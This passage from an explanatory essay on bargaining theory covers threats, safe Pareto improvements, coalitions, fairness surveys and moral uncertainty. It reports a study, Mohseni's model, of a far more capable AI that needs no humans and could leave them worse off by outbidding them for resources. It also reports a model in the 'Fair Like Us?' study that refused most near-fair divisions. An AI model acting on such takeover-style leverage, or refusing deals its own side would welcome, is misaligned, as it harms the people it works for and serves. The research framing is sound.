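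Braithwaite proposed his own rule, which gave Matthew about three evenings in five, and traced Matthew's advantage to the same difference in taste. John Rawls objected in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that giving to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice. He thought that people's claims on each other should not depend on their capacity to intimidate, and that Braithwaite's analysis lacked a morally acceptable starting point. The objection counts against using Nash's model to advise an arbitrator, but not against using it to make predictions.

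### Gauthier's baseline

David Gauthier tried to supply an acceptable starting point for bargaining in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), while keeping the idea that morality is a bargain among self-interested people. He adapted a condition from John Locke, under which nobody may improve their position by making someone else worse off than that person would have been without them. Before bargaining, the parties must give up whatever they hold through force or fraud, but they keep what they produced by their own efforts.

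Gauthier then measures what each party gives up. A party's claim is the most it could get from an agreement that leaves nobody below the baseline, and its *relative concession* is

(claim − outcome) / (claim − baseline).

The parties should choose the agreement that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible, a rule Gauthier called *minimax relative concession*. For two parties, it picks the same outcome as the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule when both rules start from the cleared baseline.

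In the fund example, the answer now depends on how the first party came by its guaranteed 30 per cent. If it earned the guarantee honestly, it gets 73.3 per cent of the fund. If it extorted the guarantee from the second party, the guarantee does not count, and the first party gets 61.8 per cent. For the musicians, both halves of Gauthier's proposal help Luke, as his share of the evenings shows:

| Rule | If failure means noise | If failure means silence |
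|---|---|---|
| Nash solution | 7% | 31% |
| Minimax relative concession | 36% | 44% |

Gauthier argues that a stronger party has reason to give up its threats, because people have reason to keep an agreement willingly only if it did not start from coercion. He illustrates this with a story about masters and slaves. The masters spend a great deal on coercion, so they offer to stop it if the slaves will serve willingly. Both sides would gain, given where they start. But once the coercion stops, the former slaves have no reason to go on serving.

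That argument works where the stronger party needs willing cooperation and cannot easily restore its threat. Masters who keep their whips within reach don't need the slaves to comply willingly. Gauthier therefore has to assume that power is roughly equal, or at least that people can identify and exclude those disposed to cheat. The people most exposed to threats often live where neither condition holds.

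The baseline also requires an account of harm that bargaining cannot provide. Without Matthew next door, Luke could play in peace every evening, which is worth 7 to him, and without Luke, Matthew would have 10. No agreement can give both of them that much. Gauthier lets people make others worse off to avoid being worse off themselves, but this seems to permit both men to play, which makes the noise the baseline again. The condition also does not help someone who has nothing through bad luck, since an employer who offers a starving man low wages has not made him worse off than he would have been alone. Gauthier's reply gives a good reason to ignore fallbacks that come from plain extortion, but it does not make the remaining fallbacks fair.

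### Threats that parties carry out

In Nash's model the parties know everything relevant and always settle, so nobody carries out a threat. Outside the model, people misjudge each other or commit themselves too early, and may then carry out their threats. In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill expect large gains from trade between groups with different moral views, but see threats as a danger to those gains. In their example, Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice does not, so Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob hands over resources. Whether Bob gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never existed, which is not true of an ordinary trade.

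A few executed threats can cancel the gains from bargaining if harm takes few resources to produce or counts for more than benefit. Suppose 99 per cent of all resources go to good uses and 1 per cent to executed threats. If each unit spent on threats does a hundred times as much harm as a unit put to good use does good, the total value is slightly below zero.

How much is lost on a given moral view depends on how it adds up good and bad. Some views put a ceiling on how good the future can be. If such a view nets bads against goods and does not weight bads much more heavily, Moorhouse and MacAskill think a mostly great future is likely, despite some executed threats. If it weights bads heavily, they think such a future is unlikely. Other views total goods and bads separately, with a ceiling on the goods. Once the goods reach the ceiling, further goods cannot make up for further bads, so the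 future ends up no better than neutral if the bads have an equally large limit, and probably worse than nothing if they have none. On views with no ceiling on the good, the outcome is uncertain even when bads get no extra weight, because people who hold these views want nearly all resources for their own purposes and gain little from compromise.

These conclusions rest on the assumption that executed threats take up a small but meaningful fraction of resources, and nobody has a good estimate of that fraction. Moorhouse and MacAskill say they have not studied threats closely and that little public writing on them exists, partly because discussing threats can make them more likely. Even unexecuted threats can do damage, because people with better values may be less willing to make threats and so lose their resources to those who do. A law against threats would help, but Moorhouse and MacAskill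 doubt that every group would accept one or that it would last.

### When both sides want to be fair

Bargains can also fail between parties who make no threats and want a fair deal. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) give an example in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, where two players each choose B or S. If both choose B, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2, and if their choices differ, both get nothing. The utilitarian rule favours B, which has the larger total, and the egalitarian rule favours S. The Nash solution is a coin toss between both choosing B and both choosing S, with expected utilities of 3 and 1.5. If one player insists on the utilitarian choice and the other on the egalitarian one, both get nothing.

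To test whether this happens in practice, Stastny and colleagues trained simple AI agents on repeated games and then paired agents from separate training runs. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the new partners typically cooperated. In games like the one above, agents did somewhat worse with new partners that followed the same fairness rule and much worse with those that followed a different one. In a game about collecting coins, some agents treated moves that served another impartial rule as cheating and punished them.

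Stastny and colleagues then gave each agent a set of acceptable rules. An agent that noticed its partner following a different rule would pick again from its own set. Cooperation now failed only when the two sets had no rule in common. But an agent that accepted either of two rules always ended up with its partner's favourite if the partner accepted only one. An agent therefore gains by being stubborn with a flexible partner, much as it does by committing to a threat, but two agents that insist on different rules get nothing. The 2021 agents were far simpler than current systems and knew each other's payoffs exactly, but the dilemma doesn't depend on either fact.

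### Safe Pareto improvements

A later line of work looks for agreements that the parties can accept without first settling who should give way. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022) introduced the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, using the example of two countries that both want to annex an oil-rich desert and would go to war if both insisted. Each country leaves the dispute to a delegate. A *safe Pareto improvement* changes the delegates' instructions or the rules of the contest so that neither country ends up worse off, whatever the delegates would have done otherwise.

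*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives payoffs that fit such a dispute. Each side can press its claim or hold back. The second side can also give up completely, which is worth 8 to the first side and 0 to the second. Holding back is always better for the second side, so it would never give up without compensation.

| Delegates' choices | Original payoffs | Payoffs after the agreement |
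|---|---|---|
| Both press | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first presses | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second presses | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both hold back | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

The two sides may be unable to reach a simple compromise here. If each expects the other to back down, each expects to get 5, and no agreement gives both that much. They can agree, however, that the delegates will write their choices on paper instead of acting on them. If both write "press", a lottery gives a 5 in 12 chance of a real clash, and otherwise both hold back. In the other three cases, the second side gives up completely, and the first receives 8 and gives the second 3, 5 or 4 of that, depending on the case.

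Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the delegates face the same strategic problem as before and have reason to make the same choices. The agreement makes a clash milder, but it also reduces the gain from pressing, rather than holding back, against a side that holds back, from 2 to 1. If each side chooses at random so that the other does equally well by pressing or holding back, each presses one time in six, both before and after the agreement.

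The method works only if commitments are binding, people treat the new game exactly like the old one, and a suitable improvement exists. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games for each size from three to nine actions per player. The kind of improvement that Oesterheld and Conitzer first studied existed in 6 per cent of the games. Written choices like those above raised the figure to 9 per cent without payments between the players and to 46 per cent with them, though in most of that 46 per cent only one player could gain. Oesterheld and Conitzer also proved that under some assumptions finding an improvement is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. The written-choice versions are easier to compute.

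When several improvements exist, the parties still have to agree on one. This is a bargaining problem with the original game as its disagreement point. Payments make the choice more contentious because they let the parties shift gains from one to the other. Disputes over fairness can therefore return, although parties who fail to agree now lose only the chance of an improvement.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, studied how much parties can secure without settling that dispute. In their model, each party submits a computer program that can read the other's code and renegotiate a wasteful outcome. Under certain assumptions about the parties' beliefs, each can count on at least the lowest payoff it gets in any efficient outcome. DiGiovanni and colleagues also prove that renegotiation guarantees no more than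 that. If pressing and holding back are the only options in the game above, the guaranteed payoff is 1, which is little for a side that hoped for 5 but much better than −9.

None of this removes threat advantage. The side that would have won the original contest still does better in the new one, so Rawls's objection applies equally to the new division. Safe Pareto improvements are better seen as a way to reduce the damage from executed threats.

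### Three or more parties

When there are three parties, two can agree and leave the third out. Suppose the donor now lets three parties, A, B and C, divide the fund and requires only two signatures. Each party cares only about its own share.

A, B and C might begin with a third each. A and B can do better by taking half each and leaving C with nothing. C then offers A 60 per cent and keeps 40, which both prefer to the previous deal. B, now left out, offers C an even split, which C prefers to 40 per cent. This leaves A with nothing, as C was after the first deal, so the cycle of offers can continue forever.

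Cleverer offers would not help. For a division to be safe, every pair must already receive the whole fund between them, since otherwise that pair could take all of it and both do better. Writing the shares as *a*, *b* and *c*, this requires

*a* + *b* ≥ 1, *b* + *c* ≥ 1 and *a* + *c* ≥ 1.

Adding these inequalities gives 2(*a* + *b* + *c*) ≥ 3, so the shares would have to total at least one and a half times the fund. The *core*, game theorists' term for the set of divisions that no coalition can overturn, is therefore empty. An equal three-way split would be safe if a pair acting without the third party could get at most two thirds of the fund.

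The Nash solution for three parties would still give each a third, but it assumes that any refusal sends everyone back to the disagreement point. When pairs can act alone, an arbitrator needs a reason to ignore what a pair could get without the third party, such as a rule that all three must sign. Without such a reason, the result depends on details that the feasible set leaves out, such as who speaks first or when an offer becomes binding. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed looking for a stable set of divisions instead of a single one. One such set contains the three divisions in which two parties take half each, which reflects the idea that some pair will form but does not determine which.

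Coalitions can also leave a party with nothing when the core is not empty. Suppose A owns the only machine for a job, and A can earn the whole fund with either B or C as the operator. The only division in the core gives everything to A, because B and C undercut each other. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, pays each party the average of what it adds when the parties join one at a time in random order. It gives A two thirds and the operators a sixth each. This may look fairer, but A and B could earn the whole fund without C and split C's sixth between them. B and C could prevent such a deal by bargaining as one, which is a large part of the case for trade unions.

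### Bargaining with a far more capable AI

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, applies these ideas to the hope that humans and advanced AI will stay on good terms because they need each other. He compares two starting points: how well off each side would be without the other, which resembles Gauthier's baseline, and the disagreement point. The disagreement point may be much worse for humans, since an AI that cannot reach a deal with them might also take what they already have.

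In Mohseni's model, humans and a population of AI systems divide one unit of resources. A share *x* gives humans a utility of 1 − e^(−*sx*), where *s* measures how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, *s* was 1 and humans had everything, so their utility was 0.632. AI raises *s*. In one of his illustrations *s* is 3, so humans need only a third of the resources to be as well off as before. If humans get enough to sustain their labour and institutions, the AI systems produce an amount κ of whatever they value from each unit of resources. Otherwise they produce only a fraction θ of that amount, so a higher θ means they depend less on humans. The two sides reach the weighted Nash solution.

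The first case is an AI that cares nothing for humans. It produces κ(1 − *x*) with their cooperation and κθ if it keeps all the resources and works without them, so it gains from a deal only if *x* is below 1 − θ. The AI's capability κ cancels out, so this limit depends only on how much it needs people. With *s* = 3, humans can end up better off than before AI only if θ is below two thirds. At θ = 0.5, the AI could accept leaving them almost half the resources, more than enough to make them better off. At θ = 0.8, it would leave them at most a fifth, worth 0.451.

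The parties may also fail to reach a good deal even when one is possible. If conflict would leave humans with half of what they had before AI, and the AI has nearly all the bargaining weight, humans get barely more than 0.316. Both sides accept this deal and it wastes nothing, but humans would have been twice as well off if the AI had never existed. Humans do better if they can inflict losses on the AI when talks fail, but those losses must grow with what the AI can produce.

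Once the AI needs nobody, humans stay above their old level only if the AI cares about them. When the AI also has all the bargaining weight, Mohseni calculates that, for *s* = 3, the weight it puts on human utility rather than its own goal must exceed κ/(κ + 1.10). This threshold is 0.90 when κ is 10 and 0.999 when κ is 1,000.

The need for nearly perfect care depends on assuming that the AI's goals are insatiable, so that extra resources become more valuable to it as its capability grows. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of parameters. Under this assumption, the required weight was 0.9 or more in 42 per cent of them. It was never that high when the value of the AI's goals did not grow with capability. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges he chose and are not probabilities. He also assumes, but does not show, that greater capability brings independence, more bargaining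 power and a greater ability to hurt humans. An AI that could get what it wants without touching human resources would leave people no worse off than before. Mohseni accepts this, but replies that an AI could leave humans with less without a war, by outbidding them for land and energy.

Humans may not bargain as one party either. If the AI can buy what it needs from any of several identical groups, they undercut each other until each gets only its disagreement payoff, like the two machine operators. In one of Mohseni's examples, an elite of 5 per cent of the population controls computing and its supply chain. The elite stays above its pre-AI level until θ passes 0.92, even if the AI doesn't care about it at all, whereas everyone else already needs the AI to put a weight of 0.81 on their utility at θ = 0.5. Their position depends heavily on two further assumptions, that they have less bargaining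 power than the elite and more to lose from conflict. When Mohseni gives them the elite's values for both, they need no care from the AI at θ = 0.5.

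## Which compromises people judge best

An official choosing between health projects may want to know which agreement people would regard as fair. Neither Nash's axioms nor the alternating-offers game shows this. Moore and colleagues studied the question in surveys that compared the utilitarian sum with the Nash product.

### The sum against the product

Participants read that their local health department wanted advice on three proposals. Each proposal would benefit three groups of 33 people by different amounts, through shorter waits, shorter journeys, cheaper visits or longer lives. Participants had to pick the "best compromise". In one scenario the proposals cut the average cost of a visit by these amounts, in dollars:

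| Proposal | First group | Second group | Third group | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 51 | 1 | 1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The sum favours the second proposal and the product favours the third. When every benefit is 1, 51 or 101, the two rules favour different proposals in only 162 of 19,657 scenarios, or 0.8 per cent, but this rises to about 17 per cent when benefits can be any whole number from 1 to 101. Moore and colleagues also applied both rules to three collections of moral judgements that AI researchers use. The rules conflicted in 0.7 per cent of cases in one and 1 per cent in another. For the third, the paper reports 15 per cent, but the counts printed beside that figure give 1.5 per cent.

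The main survey used 18 conflicts from the coarser set, each with all four kinds of benefit. One group of 102 participants saw only the numbers. A second group also saw bar charts, in which the proposal with the largest sum covers the largest area. A third saw three-dimensional blocks, in which the proposal with the largest product has the largest volume. A fourth saw both the bar charts and the blocks.

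| Display | Chose the product's proposal | Chose the sum's proposal | Chose the remaining proposal | Chose the shared favourite when the rules agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures only | 54% | 17% | 29% | 42% |
| Bar charts | 76% | 12% | 12% | 73% |
| Blocks | 67% | 18% | 15% | 64% |
| Both charts | 73% | 11% | 16% | 76% |

The product beat the sum under every display. Its margin was widest with the bar charts, even though these should have helped the sum. People who saw only numbers seem to have struggled. When both rules favoured the same proposal, just 42 per cent of these people's answers matched it, compared with the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

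### What the scenarios can separate

With only three possible values, the sum and the product rank two proposals in opposite orders only when one gives 1, 101 and 101, in some order, and the other gives 51 to everyone. All 18 conflicts are therefore versions of the example above, and the product always favors the equal split. A participant who simply preferred equal shares would have sided with the product every time.

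These scenarios also cannot distinguish the product from a rule that helps the worst-off group first and breaks ties by looking at the next worst-off. Any proposal that leaves a group with 1 has a product of at most 10,201, and every other proposal has a product of at least 132,651. The two rules therefore rank every possible proposal in the same order on these values.

Tests with finer benefit values are more informative. For example, benefits of 10, 100 and 100 have a larger product than 20 for each person (100,000 against 8,000), but the 20s rank higher under maximin. Moore and colleagues report that participants again favoured the product over the sum when benefits could take any value up to 101, and strongly preferred it to maximin across the two sets.

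The product also beat a sum with a penalty for inequality wherever the two disagreed. But the two never disagreed on the scenarios used when the penalty had a weight of 0.2 or 0.3, on a scale from 0 (the plain sum) to 1 (inequality alone). The surveys are good evidence against the plain sum as an account of what people call a compromise, but much weaker evidence that people use anything like multiplication.

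A belief that nobody should fall below some minimum might explain the answers equally well. In experiments by Norman Frohlich and others in the 1980s, most groups wanted to maximize average income while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. Someone with that view would also reject a proposal that saves one group a single dollar.

The tiny benefit also affects the product. If every group would lose an existing discount of 30 dollars by failing to agree, the gains relative to disagreement would be 31, 131 and 131 dollars under the second proposal and 81 dollars each under the third. The product would then narrowly favour the unequal proposal, by 531,991 to 531,441. Nobody knows whether participants would also have switched to that proposal.

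The participants also belonged to none of the groups, had no veto and lost nothing whatever they chose. Their answers show what people recommend to others, which may differ from what they would accept themselves. The instructions may also have favored the equal split, because they reminded participants that several parties might have to accept slightly less to balance the group's desires. The sample was unusual, since all the participants were American online workers who had passed an initial chart-reading test that four in five applicants failed.

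### Language models on similar tasks

Moore and colleagues gave the same task to language models from 2023 and early 2024. When the product and sum rules disagreed, GPT-4 chose the product rule's proposal in 83 to 93 per cent of cases and never chose the sum rule's. But when the two rules agreed, it did better than chance only if the prompt contained a worked calculation of the product. A tendency to favour equal splits may explain its answers better than an understanding of either rule.

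Nobody seems to have repeated the task with newer models, but several experiments are related. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked models from 2024 to divide goods among other people. The models rarely equalized the recipients' utilities when they had to come up with a division themselves, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet consistently did when they could choose from a menu. The health scenarios also used a menu.

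Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had 20 models assign tasks, which stood for paid work, to recipients of unequal ability. They concluded that most models put productivity ahead of equality. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, scored 0.415 for equality and 44 for productivity. Among the paper's own baselines, a simple rule that gave each task to whoever had received the fewest scored 0.959 and 39, and a rule that aimed only at productivity scored 122 for productivity. GPT-5 gave up a lot of equality for little extra productivity compared with the simple rule, which looks more like poor allocation than utilitarian priorities.

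In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026), by contrast, all 11 models ranked justice above the other three principles of medical ethics. They mostly applied justice as equal shares, and less often as shares according to need.

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 150 people who had answered the same questions about dividing goods. In each case, four parties shared ten objects, and the model or person, as one of the recipients, judged whether their own bundle was acceptable. In one comparison, the bundles were worth at least a quarter of the total value, or close to it, and participants could see what everyone else received. People accepted 86 per cent of these bundles, while GPT-5.6-Terra accepted 19 per cent. Models also accepted most swaps that benefited both sides, whereas people accepted fewer than half, but most models never gave anything up to benefit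 another party. There is often no exactly fair way to divide indivisible objects, so a negotiator as strict as GPT-5.6-Terra could refuse deals that its own side would have welcomed.

A model may look egalitarian or utilitarian depending on whether it chooses a division, creates one or receives one, so these results do not establish a single machine view of fairness.

### Bargaining for real money

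In laboratory bargaining, participants keep the money they negotiate. *Two-person bargaining* (Nydegger and Owen, 1974) tested Nash's axioms on thirty pairs under three sets of conditions. Some pairs divided a dollar with no cap on either party's share, and they split it equally. Other pairs also split the dollar equally, even though one party could get no more than 60 cents. This result fits Nash's axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives, whereas the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would have given the party without the cap 62.5 cents.

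The remaining pairs divided 60 poker chips, each worth two cents to one party and one cent to the other. If both value money in proportion to its amount, Nash's rule gives each 30 chips. The pairs instead agreed on 20 and 40, so each person took home 40 cents. The results were consistent with symmetry and independence of irrelevant alternatives, but not with independence of utility scale. Nydegger and Owen suggested that people compare their gains with each other's whenever they can.

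Money is an imperfect measure of utility, so in an experiment published in 1979, Alvin Roth and Michael Malouf had pairs bargain over lottery tickets. Each party's tickets gave it a chance at its own prize. Because a party could only win its prize or get nothing, its chance of winning could serve as its utility, whatever its attitude to risk. Nash's rule then gives each party half the tickets, even if one prize is worth three times the other. When each party knew only its own prize, pairs mostly settled near that division. When both parties knew both prizes, agreements shifted towards equal expected winnings, with more tickets for the party whose prize was smaller. Roth and Malouf (1982) review these results and test further how such information affects bargaining.

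Independence of scale therefore seems to hold when people cannot compare their gains. When they can, some want equal tickets and others want equal money, and each side can call its standard fair. In later experiments of this kind, between a tenth and a fifth of attempts ended with no deal, and the AI agents that held to different fairness rules failed to agree in a similar way.

People also gain less from a strong fallback than the theory predicts. Suppose two people who value every dollar equally divide 20 dollars and would get 8 and 2 without a deal. Nash's rule gives them 13 and 7. In most experiments the researcher assigns the fallbacks, so a party might feel no right to exploit a good one. In *The effects of bargaining institution and the 50–50 norm*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2017) made participants earn their fallbacks. The participants still responded less to their bargaining position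 than the theory predicts. In about a quarter of cases, one party's fallback was worth more than half the money, so an equal split would have left that party worse off than no deal.

Ideas of fairness can also follow from what people are used to. Moore and colleagues identify one earlier experiment, by Ken Binmore and three others in 1993, that compared the sum with the product. Participants first practised against computers that steered them towards one of four bargaining solutions, then played each other. They were harder to steer towards the utilitarian solution than towards the others. Afterwards, they tended to say that whatever their own group had ended up doing was fair. If that is typical, surveys of fairness partly record local custom, and people with a different history of bargaining could give different answers.

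### Middle options in a moral dilemma

Some moral psychologists doubt that people can balance certain moral values against each other. Fiery Cushman and Joshua Greene proposed that an emotional ban on harming bystanders is not negotiable, so that people facing a dilemma flip between two extremes and no middle option feels right. Most experiments could not test this because they offered only the extremes, such as pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley or letting it kill five others.

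Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, added options between the two extremes of a moral dilemma. They asked 1,745 people how a country certain of victory should end a war. Bombing civilians would bring an earlier surrender and save soldiers on both sides. In one version, six million soldiers die if there is no bombing, and every million civilians killed saves one and a half million soldiers. If four million civilians are killed, almost all the soldiers survive.

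Each participant judged 21 versions twice, with different information about who had supported the war or volunteered for it. Seventy-one per cent chose an intermediate option in at least one of the two rounds. Most did so too often for mistakes to explain it. Participants also took reasons into account, sparing more civilians when the soldiers had volunteered. Depending on the description, between 71 and 78 per cent passed a standard test of consistent preferences, never contradicting their earlier choices. About 1 per cent of random answers would have passed.

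Guzmán and colleagues fitted a formula to the average answers. The formula corresponds to an inequality aversion of about 0.5 in the family of rules that runs from the sum to maximin, halfway between the sum and the product. When neither soldiers nor civilians had wanted the war, the formula implies sparing about 2.0 million civilians and 2.9 million soldiers in the version above. But participants disagreed widely, with 31 per cent taking the same extreme position in all 21 versions under that description.

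The study shows that many people can weigh a prohibition against a benefit. But each participant was balancing values they already held, so it does not show that two camps with opposed prohibitions would reach a compromise. The list offered participants several middle options, which may also have suggested that one of them was reasonable.

### Compromises to refuse

A compromise that most people like can still be wrong. Avishai Margalit, in *On Compromise and Rotten Compromises* (2010), defines a rotten compromise as an agreement to establish or maintain an inhuman regime, one of cruelty and humiliation. He accepts many unjust compromises for the sake of peace but thinks nobody should make a rotten one, whatever it achieves. His examples include the Munich agreement with Hitler in 1938 and the protection of slavery in the US Constitution, which northern delegates accepted to keep the southern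 states in the union.

Enslaved people had no seat at the constitutional convention, so a bargaining model of the delegates leaves out their interests. Adding them as a party would give them only limited protection. If slavery continues without a deal, slavery is their disagreement point, so Nash's rule would require some gain for them, but slightly milder slavery would count as a gain. Margalit's ban in effect removes such agreements from the feasible set before anyone bargains, and the reason for doing so has to come from outside bargaining theory.

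Critics reply that refusal can leave the victims worse off. If the northern states had walked away, slavery might have lasted longer in a separate southern country. An absolute ban forbids the agreement even if the enslaved would have preferred it to the alternative. Margalit's defenders can point out that politicians are poor judges of such alternatives. Neville Chamberlain, for example, came home from Munich believing that he had secured peace. This poor judgment is a good reason for a very strong presumption against rotten compromises, but not quite enough to justify a ban without exceptions.

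An agreement can also have decent terms and still require someone to act against their convictions. Bernard Williams raised this problem in 1973 with the case of George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons and is offered a job developing them. If George refuses, a more zealous chemist will take the post. Adding up the consequences favours accepting, but Williams thought that deciding this way cuts George off from the commitments his life is built on, and so attacks his integrity.

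Bargaining theory is open to the same complaint, because a utility scale treats every conviction as tradable. The illustrative utility of 0.7 for the 14-day limit implies that an opponent of embryo research would give up the limit for a 75 per cent chance of a total ban and a 25 per cent chance of no limit. Someone who regards the research as killing may refuse to think in such terms.

Martin Benjamin replies in *Splitting the Difference* (1990) that integrity depends on all of a person's values together. An opponent of embryo research may also care about living peacefully with people who disagree, and may admit that the question is hard. Voting for a limit can then fit her values as a whole better than holding out. This defence works better for a legislator than for a technician who would have to do the experiments. The law can treat the two differently, as the Act that set the limit does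 by letting conscientious objectors refuse to take part in the work it regulates. Integrity is a weaker reason for refusal when other people suffer the consequences, and steadfastness has little value when the cause is bad.

### The pull of the middle

A different mistake is to assume that the truth lies between two opposing views. If one engineer says that a bridge can carry 10 tonnes and another says 30, a limit of 20 may still allow a load that brings it down. Splitting the difference also rewards exaggeration. Suppose one party to a fund asks for half and the other, who would be content with 60 per cent, asks for everything. The midpoint gives the second party 75 per cent, but it would have received 55 if it had asked for 60. Exaggerating an opening demand does not change the outcome under Nash's rule, because the demand affects neither the feasible set nor the disagreement point.

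Moving towards the middle makes sense when people are estimating the same fact, are about equally reliable and make independent errors, because averaging then cancels some of those errors. Moral camps rarely meet these conditions, since their members learn from each other and often share the same bias.

A compromise can have merits besides being near the truth. The Warnock committee based its fourteen-day limit on the primitive streak rather than on the midpoint between the two camps. Both camps could understand that reason, even if neither found it decisive, and inspectors could check whether laboratories kept to the limit.

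## Nash bargaining between moral theories in one mind

A legislator voting on embryo research may think it 60 per cent likely that early embryos have little moral status and 40 per cent likely that destroying one is close to killing a person. Some philosophers, including Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson, hold that she ought to do what the correct moral theory requires, regardless of her doubts. Greaves, in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*, objects that this gives her too little guidance, because she does not know which theory is correct. Philosophers who think her doubts should affect her vote have mostly defended one of two rules.

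### Two standard answers

The simpler rule, *my favourite theory*, is to follow whichever theory one has the highest credence in. It needs no comparison between theories, but it ignores how much is at stake. Suppose the legislator had 51 per cent credence in a theory on which allowing research is slightly better than a ban, and 49 per cent in one on which it is a catastrophe. Under this rule, she would vote to allow it. The rule also depends on how she counts theories. If her 60 per cent credence in the permissive view is split evenly between two versions that differ on a minor point, each gets 30 per cent, and the prohibitive theory becomes her favourite at 40 per cent, even though she finds it no more believable than before.

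The more popular rule is to *maximise expected choiceworthiness*. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for it according to a given theory, so it plays the role of utility. The rule is to multiply an option's choiceworthiness under each theory by the credence in that theory, add the results and pick the option with the highest total. Suppose a diner is 60 per cent confident that eating meat is fine and 40 per cent confident that it is on a par with cannibalism. If a meat dish is worth 1 more than a vegetarian one on the first view and 100 less on the second, its expected choiceworthiness relative to the vegetarian dish is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 100 = −39.4. The diner should therefore order the vegetarian dish, which seems sensible, whereas following their favourite theory would mean ordering the meat.

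Defenders of the rule argue that people should treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant reply in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (2025) that a gambler can count every outcome in dollars, whereas it is very controversial whether moral theories share any scale. In the diner's case, neither view implies that the wrong of cannibalism is 100 times as large as a slight preference for the taste of meat.

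Even with a common scale, the rule can be *fanatical*, meaning that a theory with a tiny credence dictates the choice because the stakes are enormous if it is true. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects feel nothing but knows that about ten billion billion are alive, more than a billion for every human being. If a sentient insect counted as much as a person, a one-in-a-million credence in insect sentience would make insects matter over a thousand times as much as humanity in expectation. Following the rule, Heiyau would devote nearly all her time and money to a project she thinks is almost certainly worthless. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) presses this objection and proposes non-fanatical rules modelled on ways of adding up welfare across a society.

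### Theories as parties

Nick Bostrom suggested in 2009 that an undecided person imagine a parliament in which moral theories have delegates in proportion to her credences, and Newberry and Ord worked on the same analogy in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021). Greaves and Cotton-Barratt have the theories bargain without voting. In their model, the person should choose the option with the largest weighted Nash product, using her credences, *p* in the first theory and 1 − *p* in the second, as the bargaining weights. It makes no difference whether she counts two versions of a theory that agree about the options as one theory or two. If she has credence 0.3 in each, they contribute *x*^0.3 × *x*^0.3, which equals the *x*^0.6 they would contribute as one theory.

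For the disagreement point, which a theorist has to choose, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider several candidates:

- Worst outcomes. Each theory gets the utility of the option it ranks lowest, even if no single option is the worst for all of them.
- Random dictator. A lottery picks one theory, with chances equal to the credences, and the person does what that theory ranks highest.
- Doing nothing, or doing whatever would be best if morality were left out of account.

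If the legislator can choose only between a ban and no limit, each theory's worst outcome is the other's best. If *q* is the probability of no limit, the product is *q*^0.6 × (1 − *q*)^0.4, which is largest at *q* = 0.6, so she should draw lots with a 60 per cent chance of no limit. Using the random-dictator point gives the same lottery, because that lottery is already the fallback and no alternative is better for both theories. With only two options, the stakes do not affect the probabilities. In Greaves's version of the meat case, someone with 90 per cent credence that eating meat is permissible should eat it with 90 per cent probability, however wrong it is on the other view.

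A middle option changes this. Suppose no limit, the 14-day limit and a ban again have the utilities (1, 0), (0.7, 0.7) and (0, 1), with worst outcomes as the fallback. Shifting a small probability from the 14-day limit to no limit gains the permissive theory 3 units of utility for every 7 that the prohibitive theory loses. Since both start from 0.7, their percentage changes are in the same ratio. The shift therefore raises the product only if 3*p* is more than 7(1 − *p*), which means *p* must be above 0.7. By the same reasoning, a shift towards a ban raises the product only if *p* is below 0.3. The legislator should therefore vote for the 14-day limit if *p* is from 0.3 to 0.7. If *p* is 0.8, she should draw lots, with a one in three chance of no limit and a two in three chance of the 14-day limit.

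The range depends on the fallback. If the fallback is a random dictator instead of the worst outcomes, the 14-day limit wins only for credences from about 0.44 to 0.56, because a theory with more credence then has a better fallback as well as a larger weight.

Expected choiceworthiness can also select the middle option, so that option's success is no reason to prefer bargaining. If the legislator treats the numbers as sharing a unit, the three options have expected scores of *p*, 0.7 and 1 − *p*, and the 14-day limit again wins when *p* is from 0.3 to 0.7. The two rules differ only outside that range, where expected choiceworthiness picks an extreme option and never needs a lottery.

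### One deal for two choices

Bargaining looks better when several issues are open at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Jenny, who must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to efforts to prevent human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism, which judges acts by the total welfare they produce, and in common-sense morality.

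| Jenny's choices | Utilitarian theory | Common-sense theory |
|---|---|---|
| Fund extinction work, kill one | 10 | −10 |
| Fund extinction work, let two die | 9 | 9 |
| Help the homeless, kill one | −9 | −9 |
| Help the homeless, let two die | −10 | 10 |

Under utilitarianism, the donation matters much more than the killing, because it changes the score by 19 and the killing changes it by 1. The reverse is true under common-sense morality.

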